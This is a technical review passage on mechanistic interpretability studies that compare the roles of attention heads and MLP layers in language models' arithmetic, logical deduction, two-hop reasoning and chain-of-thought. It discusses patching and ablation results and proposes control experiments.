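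The pattern also depends on how well a model does arithmetic. With additional training, Pythia 2.8B's accuracy on three-operand questions rose from 0.9% to 39.7%, and the late MLPs' share rose from 13.5% to 24.7%. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that in models that are good at arithmetic, attention passes on the inputs and MLP layers combine them, but it found no such division in weaker models. A small MLP effect in a model that often gets the answer wrong is therefore poor evidence about how successful models work.

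### Intermediate results in mixed expressions

*Memory or Reasoning?* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied whether Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct computes intermediate results, such as the 4 and 5 in (7 − 3) + (9 − 4), on the way to the final answer. It estimated the effect of every connection between components at every token, using a gradient method that approximates patching without a separate run for each connection. The top 1% of connections recovered 85% of the model's performance on average. At the last token, MLPs in layers 31 to 37 helped the answer, and those in layers 41 to 44 worked against it. At the operands, only about the first 30 layers mattered.

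This broadly agrees with Stolfo and colleagues, and with *All for One*, which finds that most of the problem-specific computation happens at the last token. The scores estimate contextual effects under free attention, because the gradient passes through all later layers. They also average over states between the clean and corrupted runs, so they don't describe a single attention context.

To see which numbers the model represents, Li and colleagues copied the residual stream into the prompt "0 + (0 − 0) =" and checked the model's answer. Intermediate and final results became readable at the last token from about layer 31. In 9 of the 32 types of three-number expression, the intermediate result became less readable as the final result became more readable, which suggests that the model converts the intermediate result into the final one.

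They tested this on (X1 − X2) + (X3 − X4), where the intermediate results appear mainly at MLP 33 and the final result at layer 36 or later. They replaced the outputs of the 32 late heads most important to one of these MLPs with those from a corrupted prompt and again measured how often each number was readable.

| Heads replaced | X1 − X2 readable | X3 − X4 readable | Final result readable |
|---|---|---|---|
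| None | 47% | 36% | 81% |
| Those feeding MLP 33 | 27% | 21% | 26% |
| Those feeding MLP 36 | 47% | 42% | 21% |

Li and colleagues conclude that MLP 36 needs the intermediate results from MLP 33. The second row fits this, but it has another explanation. The operands that the first group of heads brings in may also reach MLP 36 through the residual stream, without passing through MLP 33. The two heads most important to MLP 36 attend to X1 and X3, so MLP 36 seems to receive some operands directly.

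The second row needs another run, with the same heads replaced but the output of MLP 33 restored to its clean value. If the final result becomes readable again, MLP 33 supplied what was missing. The head replacements don't measure MLP 33's isolated or contextual effects. Patching MLP 33 alone would measure the isolated effect if later attention outputs are held fixed, and then the contextual effect if they are free to change.

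### A readable number that the model does not use

Even a number that is easy to read from the residual stream may play no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three 10-layer transformers to find a single digit of a number in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model has to output

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

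For 255 in base 16 with $D = 1$, the answer is 15. The models were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of numbers and bases they had not seen in training.

The formula suggests calculating the power $B^D$ first, then the quotient, then the remainder. At the token that gives $D$, linear probes (simple regressions on a model's activations) recovered the power almost perfectly from the first layer and the quotient with an $R^2$ of 0.96 two layers later. A regression on the three input numbers alone reached an $R^2$ of only 0.50 for the quotient. The probes therefore seem to support a step-by-step calculation in which the output positions would read the quotient from the $D$ token.

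In the first of two tests, Darade and Thorat masked attention from the output positions to the $D$ token. Masking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and masking it in layers 2 to 9 lowered accuracy only to 91.04%. When they also masked layer 1, accuracy fell to 35.06%. The output positions depend mostly on what the $D$ token contains in the very early layers, before the quotient is most readable.

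The second test left the $D$ token's residual stream unchanged but replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from it at every layer. The replacements came from a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output positions used the quotient from this token, a donor with a different number or base should have changed the answer. With these donors, the models kept their original answer every time. When the donor differed only in $D$, the models gave the donor's answer in 99.84% of cases. So the output positions read the digit position from this token, but not the quotient.

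Darade and Thorat did not patch MLP layers, but their result is still evidence about the MLP layers at this token. Only the output positions come after it, so those layers can affect the answer only through the keys and values that the experiment replaced. Their contribution to the quotient was easy to decode but made no difference on the tested prompts. Some of the quantities were also highly decodable before training, so a successful probe does not necessarily show that the model learned to compute a number for later use.

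The swaps measure a contextual effect of one attention route, with the output positions free to respond. A search for a sufficient set of attention routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output positions mostly separately. The MLP layers there may therefore do the calculation, possibly computing their own quotient. To test this, the experimenter could patch those layers, first with attention held fixed and then with it free to change, using prompt pairs that change the quotient but keep the final digit.

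The same caution applies to the greater-than circuit. The residual stream entering its late MLPs arranges start years in numerical order, but removing the directions that showed this order barely changed performance.

### Chains of steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found better evidence that a model reuses its intermediate results in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", with all sums taken modulo 23 so that every number is a single token. When each step followed the one it depended on, the model solved every problem of up to five steps, the longest in its training data. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems.

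They applied the idea of a shared result to the middle of the chain. In the example, d is 15. Changing the first steps to "a=4+1, d=a+10" alters the operands but keeps d at 15, while "a=4+1, d=a+4" makes it 9. They copied activations from each changed prompt into the original run and measured the fall in the logit of the right answer. Unlike the score that Stolfo and colleagues used, this measure doesn't cancel when both prompts have the same answer. The effect of patching the residual stream faded between the second and third steps when d stayed the same, but continued when d changed. The activations that later steps rely on therefore seem to contain the value of d, not the numbers that produced it.

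When Lin and colleagues patched attention and MLP layers separately, attention mattered most in the middle layers, and MLPs mattered most in the early and final ones. They infer that early MLPs strengthen the features of operands and operators, attention passes on the intermediate results, and the last MLPs raise the probability of the right answer. Attention's role here agrees with the earlier studies, but this account doesn't identify which component turns 10 and 5 into 15. It could be an early MLP layer, or several components that each contribute too little to stand out. Patching a single layer had only marginal effects, so Lin and colleagues patched two neighbouring layers at two neighbouring tokens together.

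These are again contextual effects measured with attention free to change. For an MLP layer in the middle of the chain, holding all later attention outputs fixed would make the effect zero by construction. A more useful comparison would freeze the attention patterns but let the values change. If the effect stays the same, the MLP layer acts through the values passed to later tokens, whereas a smaller effect would mean that it also acts by changing the attention patterns.

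Lin and colleagues also limited how far back each token could attend. Each step has six tokens. With a window of six tokens, the model failed completely, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached the previous step's result. The model therefore doesn't need to read distant operands directly. But it could still have relayed those operands from step to step over several layers, so the patches with a fixed intermediate result are better evidence that it passes on results.

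This mechanism depended on the training data. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the order of the steps in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The model had learned to add and subtract the numbers directly, without tracking the variables. This works for "b=a−3" but not for "b=3−a", where every number that makes up a has to change sign. For five-step problems in forward order, accuracy was 92% when no step subtracted a variable and 3% when four steps did.

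They examined this shortcut in a larger GPT-2 that started from pretrained weights. In problems without a subtracted variable, only activations at the numbers and at the output affected the answer. In problems with "number − variable", activations at the variable also affected it. The same model can thus carry raw operands in one problem and require an intermediate value in another, so averaging patching results over both kinds of problem would hide the difference.

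### Small addition models

The comparison is simpler in one-layer transformers. No attention follows the MLP layer, so its isolated, free-attention and direct effects are the same. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained such models to add 7 to a three-digit number one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit, and to add two numbers modulo 113.

They set either the attention output or the MLP output to zero and measured how many output digits were still right:

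| MLP layer | Adding 7, attention removed | Adding 7, MLP removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.3% | 11.9% |
| Standard, a quarter of the width | 19.8% | 23.7% |
| Four experts, one used per token | 16.8% | 44.3% |
| Four experts, assigned by an untrained router | 15.8% | 49.1% |

All four models had perfect accuracy before the ablation. In the third model, a trained router sends each token to one of four small networks, called experts, so the MLP layer has its usual total size but each token uses only a quarter of it. Attention learned to do much more of the computation in this model. Because an untrained router had a similar effect, Smithline and Mascioli attribute the shift to splitting up the MLP layer and giving each token less of it, not to specialisation among the experts. The division of labour found in GPT-2 or GPT-J may therefore not hold for models with a different kind of MLP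 layer, even if they solve the same problems.

In modular addition, every model had 0.88% accuracy without attention, which is chance for 113 possible answers. This follows from the architecture, because only attention can move information about the two numbers to the last token. Removing the standard MLP layer reduced accuracy to 1.3%. Both components are necessary, but neither result shows which of them combines the two numbers.

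Two other measurements of the tens digit in the standard model seem to conflict. The MLP layer supplies about 60% of the correct digit's logit, yet swapping its output between inputs that require different operations changes the predicted digit only about 10% of the time. Swapping the attention output changes it about half the time. Smithline and Mascioli explain that the logit share measures the size of a contribution, while the swap tests whether that contribution decides between competing answers. Suppose the correct digit is 3 on one prompt and 4 on another. On both prompts, the MLP layer adds 6 to the logits of both digits, and attention adds 4 to the logit of the correct one. The MLP layer then supplies 60% of the correct digit's logit, but only swapping the attention output changes the answer.

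The results may also differ because, in an ordinary patch, the MLP layer recomputes after the attention swap. The attention result therefore includes the MLP layer's response to the new input, while the MLP result includes no response from attention. The comparison lacks a run that swaps attention while freezing the MLP output at its recipient value. If far fewer predictions change in that run than in the ordinary attention swap, attention affects the answer largely through the MLP layer.

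Donor attention would add nothing to the MLP measurement in these models. Smithline and Mascioli trained them without normalisation, so the logits are the sum of contributions from the token embedding, attention and the MLP layer. Once the attention and MLP outputs are fixed, their interaction in the logits is exactly zero, so any joint computation has to happen inside the MLP layer, when it reads attention's output. Results for the hundreds digit suggest that the MLP layer sometimes determines the answer. For that digit, swapping the MLP output changed more predictions than swapping attention did in three of the four main architectures, including the standard one.

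## Reading the comparison in logic and multi-step inference tasks

In arithmetic, most of the evidence suggests that attention retrieves the operands and MLP layers compute with them. In logical inference, by contrast, studies tend to find that patching a few attention heads changes the answer, while patching an MLP layer hardly affects it. Some researchers conclude that attention does the reasoning in these tasks and leave MLP layers out of the circuit.

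A small MLP effect supports that conclusion only if it stays small when the experimenter patches many MLP layers together, because patching one layer at a time can miss layers that are needed jointly or that can substitute for one another. Even then, the result covers only the information that differs between the two prompts.

### A logic problem with two rules

*A Implies B* (2024) studies Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B in detail on short problems with five variables. In one example, the rules are that A or B implies C and that D implies E. A and D are true, B is false, and the question is whether C is true. The prompt includes worked examples, so the models answer with a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, here that A is true.

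The researchers studied the point just before the first answer token. To get this token right, a model must already have found the right rule and the right fact. On problems with "or", Gemma-2-9B wrote a correct proof about 83% of the time and Mistral about 70%.

For the donor prompt, they changed only the variable in the question, from C to E. This changes the correct first token from A to D, because a different rule and fact become relevant. They patched one component at a time and measured its contextual effect under free attention. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model's output favors the new answer as strongly as it does on the donor prompt.

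The heads with large effects fell into four families:

| Family | Example in Gemma-2-9B | Where the head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | layer 19, head 11 | from the queried variable to the conclusion of the matching rule (over 85%) |
| Rule-moving | layer 23, head 6 | from the last token to the queried variable (about 50%) |
| Fact-processing | layer 26, head 12 | from the last token to the relevant fact (about 60%) |
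| Decision | layer 30, head 9 | from the last token to the variable that starts the answer (about 80%) |

Mistral has the same four families. Gemma-2-27B has them too, along with heads that attend to the words "and" and "or".

When the researchers patched MLP layers in Gemma-2-9B, the scores were mostly below 0.1. The exception was MLP 0, which they regard as an extension of the token embedding, as earlier work on GPT-2 small had suggested. This fits the experiment's design, since the prompts differ only in the queried letter and MLP 0 is the first MLP layer to process it.

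#### What the small scores leave open

These scores can't measure what the MLP layers compute before the question. The rules and facts come first, so everything the model computes at their tokens is identical in both runs, and patching an MLP layer there has exactly zero effect, whatever the layer does. *A Implies B* also describes the models as "lazy", meaning they do most of their reasoning after reading the question. Changing the queried variable can't establish this, because it can't detect reasoning done before the question.

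Small scores can also add up. If 20 MLP layers each scored 0.05 and their effects were additive, together they would account for the entire change of answer.

The same study shows that patching heads one at a time can miss important effects. In Mistral, heads 24 to 27 in layer 9 share their keys and values. Patching them as a group had a large effect that the single-head patches had not captured well, and the researchers added two of these heads to the circuit. A similar test on MLP layers could patch all of them after MLP 0 together, from the queried variable onwards. Running it first with attention outputs held fixed and then with them free to change would also show whether the MLP layers affect the answer by changing what later heads do.

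#### The sufficiency test

The study's sufficiency test might seem to answer this objection. The researchers ran one of the two prompts, froze the heads outside the circuit at their outputs from the other prompt, and let only the circuit's heads respond. In the table, 1 means that the model scores the right answer above the other prompt's answer by the usual margin, and −1 means that it scores the other prompt's answer higher by the same margin.

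| Heads allowed to respond | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the four families contain only 13 heads, but the researchers let the MLP layers recompute in every row of the table. They did so because, like Wang and colleagues, they treat an MLP layer as part of the path between two heads. The test therefore shows that few heads need to respond to the question, but not that the heads can work without the MLP layers.

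The score of −1.0 in the first row isn't evidence against a role for the MLP layers. If every head's output is frozen, the residual stream at the last token is the same as in the other run, so the MLP layers there receive the same input.

A stricter version would also freeze the outputs of every MLP layer except MLP 0 at their values from the other prompt. MLP 0 would stay free because it helps to encode the queried letter. If the 13 heads still scored close to 0.94, they could pass on the information from the question without any response from the later MLP layers. A much lower score would suggest that some heads need an MLP layer to process another head's output first.

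In another experiment in the study, the researchers swapped which of A and B was true and patched Mistral's keys and values at the fact tokens. Patching the keys of one group of heads in layer 16 scored about 0.34, while patching values had little effect. An MLP layer at a fact token could help form those keys and so influence where the heads attend. An experimenter would see this effect with free attention but not with frozen attention patterns.

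Attention alone can solve the problem in principle. The researchers trained small transformers without MLP layers, and one with three layers of three heads each reached 100% test accuracy. However, this model worked differently from the large models. Its second layer already contained a partial answer, and its components combined steps that the large models seem to keep separate, so we can't infer from its success what Gemma's MLP layers do.

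Other studies of reasoning circuits also leave the MLP layers running. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, GPT-2 Medium completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". A head in layer 11 lowers the logit of B, the term that appears in both premises. To test whether their circuit was sufficient, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages but did not ablate the MLP layers. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also patches selected heads and leaves every MLP layer running. Both studies therefore show which heads matter when all the MLP layers work.

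### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

A stronger test is to remove every MLP layer at once. Guo, Zhu and colleagues did this in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), using a transformer with three layers and one head per layer. Each prompt contained five chains of two links, such as A→B and B→C, in mixed order. The last token was the start of one chain, and the model had to name that chain's end.

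Skipping all the MLP layers left accuracy nearly unchanged throughout training. This is good evidence that they are unnecessary, since zero ablation usually exaggerates a component's importance. Removing them all at once also rules out one MLP layer compensating for the loss of another.

Attention solves the task in three steps:

1. In the first layer, the second item in each link copies the item before it, so the stream at B also contains A.
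2. In the second layer, the last token, which is A, attends to the B whose stream contains a matching A, and copies B.
3. In the third layer, the last token uses B to find C in the same way.

Each further hop would need another layer. The model learned this method abruptly, after about 800 training steps. Before that, it picked one of the five chain ends at random.

The MLP layers had no facts to supply in this task, because Guo and colleagues assigned the items to new chains in every prompt and storing specific links in the weights would not have helped. The ablation is also weak evidence about pretrained models, whose MLP layers have learned many other things. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, could solve a two-hop problem given in the prompt, but when the prompt contained a second chain, they guessed between the two.

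Other tasks instead require the model to recall the links from training. For example, to name the official language of the country where Mozart was born, a model needs to get from Mozart to Austria (the bridge entity) and from Austria to German, and the prompt states neither fact. Earlier work on factual recall, described in the discussion of held attention, suggests that MLP layers supply much of this information.

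*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) accepts that MLP layers recall facts progressively from layer to layer, but argues that this explanation is incomplete. Information about the final answer can become readable before the bridge entity does, which would be surprising if the model worked through the hops in order. The paper proposes that context accumulated across earlier tokens also guides recall, and that the two processes interact. If so, an MLP layer's contribution depends on its attention context, and measuring the layer's effect in isolation could understate that contribution.

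#### A correct answer without two steps

A model can also answer a two-hop question without recalling the bridge entity. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on separate facts of the form a→b and b→c, then tested whether they could infer c from a. Without further help, the models failed on these new combinations.

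To find out why, they ran GPT-2 on the first hop and copied the resulting state into a second-hop prompt, in place of b. The model could not produce c from that state. It had learned b as an output and as an input, but had not learned to treat the two as the same thing. Adding training examples that map b to itself, which Lin and colleagues call an identity bridge, made correct two-hop answers possible.

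They explain this result with a simplified model that has uniform attention, so every token counts equally. Each token $x$ contributes one row of logits, and the output is their sum:

$$f(X) = \Big(\sum_t E_{x_t}\Big) W_{proj}$$

where $E_{x_t}$ is the embedding of the token at position $t$ and $W_{proj}$ turns embeddings into logits. An example with made-up numbers shows how this can produce a two-hop answer. The possible outputs are two bridge entities, $b$ and $b'$, and two final answers, $c$ and $c'$.

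| Input | $b$ | $b'$ | $c$ | $c'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First relation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second relation | −3 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| $a$ and the first relation | **5** | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ and both relations | 2 | 0 | **4** | 3 |

The relations determine the kind of answer, and the row for $a$ determines which answer of that kind. The model goes from $a$ to $c$ without first computing $b$. It has learned this association because training tends to produce weight matrices with shared structure. The row for $b$ gives high scores to both $b$ and $c$, and the row for $a$ comes to give $c$ a high score too.

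Lin and colleagues call the simplified model "Emb–MLP", but it contains only an embedding and a projection, with no nonlinear MLP layer, so it doesn't measure what MLP layers contribute. They consider it a good proxy for GPT-2 because the two models have similar logits and both become less accurate as the number of first-hop relations rises from one to nine.

In a two-hop task, patching an MLP layer that helps the model recall the bridge entity may have little effect if the answer comes from a direct association, even though the bridge is readable. A small effect would then mean that the model didn't use the bridge on that prompt, not that attention worked through both hops.

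### Moving attention patterns between runs

Looped transformers pass their states through the same layers several times, so researchers can study how one set of weights handles successive steps. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) found that, in selected chains of stored facts, the next entity became readable while the current one was still present. It cautions that this overlap does not show that the current entity drives the next retrieval.

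In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran a causal test by moving attention patterns between runs. They gave the looped model Ouro-2.6B ten sentences about who passes a letter to whom, then asked who has it after eight steps. They had trained the model on questions of up to four steps, then frozen it and trained a linear map that adjusts each token's state before the second, third and fourth loops. The model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with this map, which they call steering, and none without it.

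Next they moved only part of the steered run's attention into the unsteered run, using 16 heads in the fourth loop:

| Run | Correct answers out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 |
| Steered | 251 |
| Unsteered, with the steered run's attention patterns | 248 |
| Unsteered, with the steered run's values | 0 |
| Unsteered, with steered patterns from an unrelated problem | 0 |
| Steered, with the unsteered run's attention patterns | 0 |

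The unsteered run already contained the values needed for the correct answers, but its heads were attending to the wrong positions. The control with patterns from an unrelated problem shows that the correct answers didn't come from a general disturbance.

The transfer was only partial in three smaller models that Wu and colleagues trained to follow paths through graphs. On average, steered patterns at the answer position raised accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Full steering reached 99.7%, and moving unsteered patterns into the steered run lowered this to 68.1%. Other parts of the state also carried some of the effect.

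Wu and colleagues also compared copying attention patterns with copying head outputs in Ouro. In each pair of prompts, a person, C, passes the letter to D under the donor's rules and to E under the recipient's. When they copied the donor's attention patterns, the heads looked up C in the recipient's rules, and the model answered E in 182 of 256 cases. When they copied the same heads' outputs, the model answered D in 240 cases.

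These results are strong evidence that attention patterns select which step Ouro takes next. They don't rule out a role for its MLP layers, because the patched run keeps its own values and continues normally, with every MLP layer active. Earlier MLP layers may also have helped form the queries and keys that produce these patterns. To test this, one could steer the model while holding its MLP outputs at their unsteered values, and check whether the heads still attend to the right positions.

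### When the model writes out its steps

In the experiments above, the model has to find the answer, or the first word of a proof, without writing anything down. If it writes out its steps, each new token becomes part of the attention context, and later heads can fetch a result from that text instead of relying on a value the model computed silently.

A patch can then affect the answer in two ways. Suppose a model adds 11 and 7, writes 18, doubles it and writes 36. A patch to an MLP layer in the first step makes it write 32 instead of 18. If the model continues from 32, it will probably end with 64. If the experimenter keeps the original 18 in the text, later heads can read it and the answer may still be 36. The first result includes the effect of the changed text, while the second includes only the effect of changed activations.

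Holding attention fixed is also harder to define when the patched model generates different text, because the stored attention patterns and outputs come from the recipient run's text and may not fit the new text. A clean comparison between the isolated and contextual effects therefore needs the same text in both runs, and the effects on freely generated text are a separate measurement.

A model can use the same attention heads at several points in a written proof. *A Implies B* reports that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral, after writing the first fact, reuse their rule-locating and decision heads to write the rule. The heads then attend to different positions because the text, and so the attention context, has grown.

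#### Deductive traces

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied multi-step proofs in four models. At each step, the model lists the known facts, chooses one or more as premises, chooses a rule and writes the conclusion. Most of the model's uncertainty occurred when it chose a premise, decided whether to add another, or chose the rule.

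To test how a model reads a fact, the researchers changed it both in the problem and in the trace's list of known facts. If they had changed only the problem, later heads could still have read the old fact from the trace.

Restoring one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised the probability of the correct rule by more than 30 percentage points, and the largest single-head effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points. When Nguyen and colleagues set a selected 3% or so of the heads to zero, the accuracy of individual reasoning steps fell to nearly zero in all four models. Removing the same number of random heads reduced accuracy much less. The selected heads weren't specific to deduction, since removing all of them also lowered scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU more than random ablation did.

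Nguyen and colleagues did not test MLP layers. They explain this by citing earlier work that assigns information routing to attention and factual memory to MLP layers, and they cite *A Implies B* as further support. But the low MLP scores in *A Implies B* come from a different task and were measured before the model had written anything. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that MLP layers may also contribute. Their results show that certain heads are necessary, but MLP layers could be necessary too.

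#### Single and joint patches in chain-of-thought

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, found no comparable single head in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used 32 word problems and two kinds of prompt, one that led the model to write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) and one that led it to answer directly. They copied head outputs from each token of the written reasoning into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is".

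Copying the outputs of a selected group of heads together moved the model's output substantially towards that of the run with written reasoning, while copying one head at a time produced no meaningful shift. Head outputs from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it. The donor heads could attend to a written solution that was absent from the recipient prompt, so part of the effect may come from information about that solution. The partial transfer between problems suggests that some of the effect is not specific to one problem.

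Single patches alone would have missed these heads, and may likewise have missed MLP layers in *A Implies B*.

Dura and colleagues then set groups of heads to zero and measured accuracy with three kinds of prompt:

| Heads set to zero | Written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.63% | 31.25% | 34.38% |
| Selected by patching with written reasoning | 0% | 12.50% | 9.38% |
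| Selected by patching with random activations | 12.50% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Chosen at random | 37.50% | 15.63% | 34.38% |

The selected heads clearly matter when the model writes out its reasoning. But the third row is a stricter control than the fourth, because the output is especially sensitive to the third row's heads. With written reasoning, the gap between the second and third rows is only four problems out of 32. The model also made errors that had little to do with reasoning, such as leaving out the phrase that introduces the answer or copying material from the worked example.

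The ablation applied to every token the model wrote, so an early mistake could cause errors in all the later steps. Supplying a correct written solution and ablating the heads only at the final answer would show how much of the fall from 65.63% came from errors in the earlier steps. Patching MLP layers under the same conditions, alone and in groups, would show whether they still contribute when the intermediate results are already written out.
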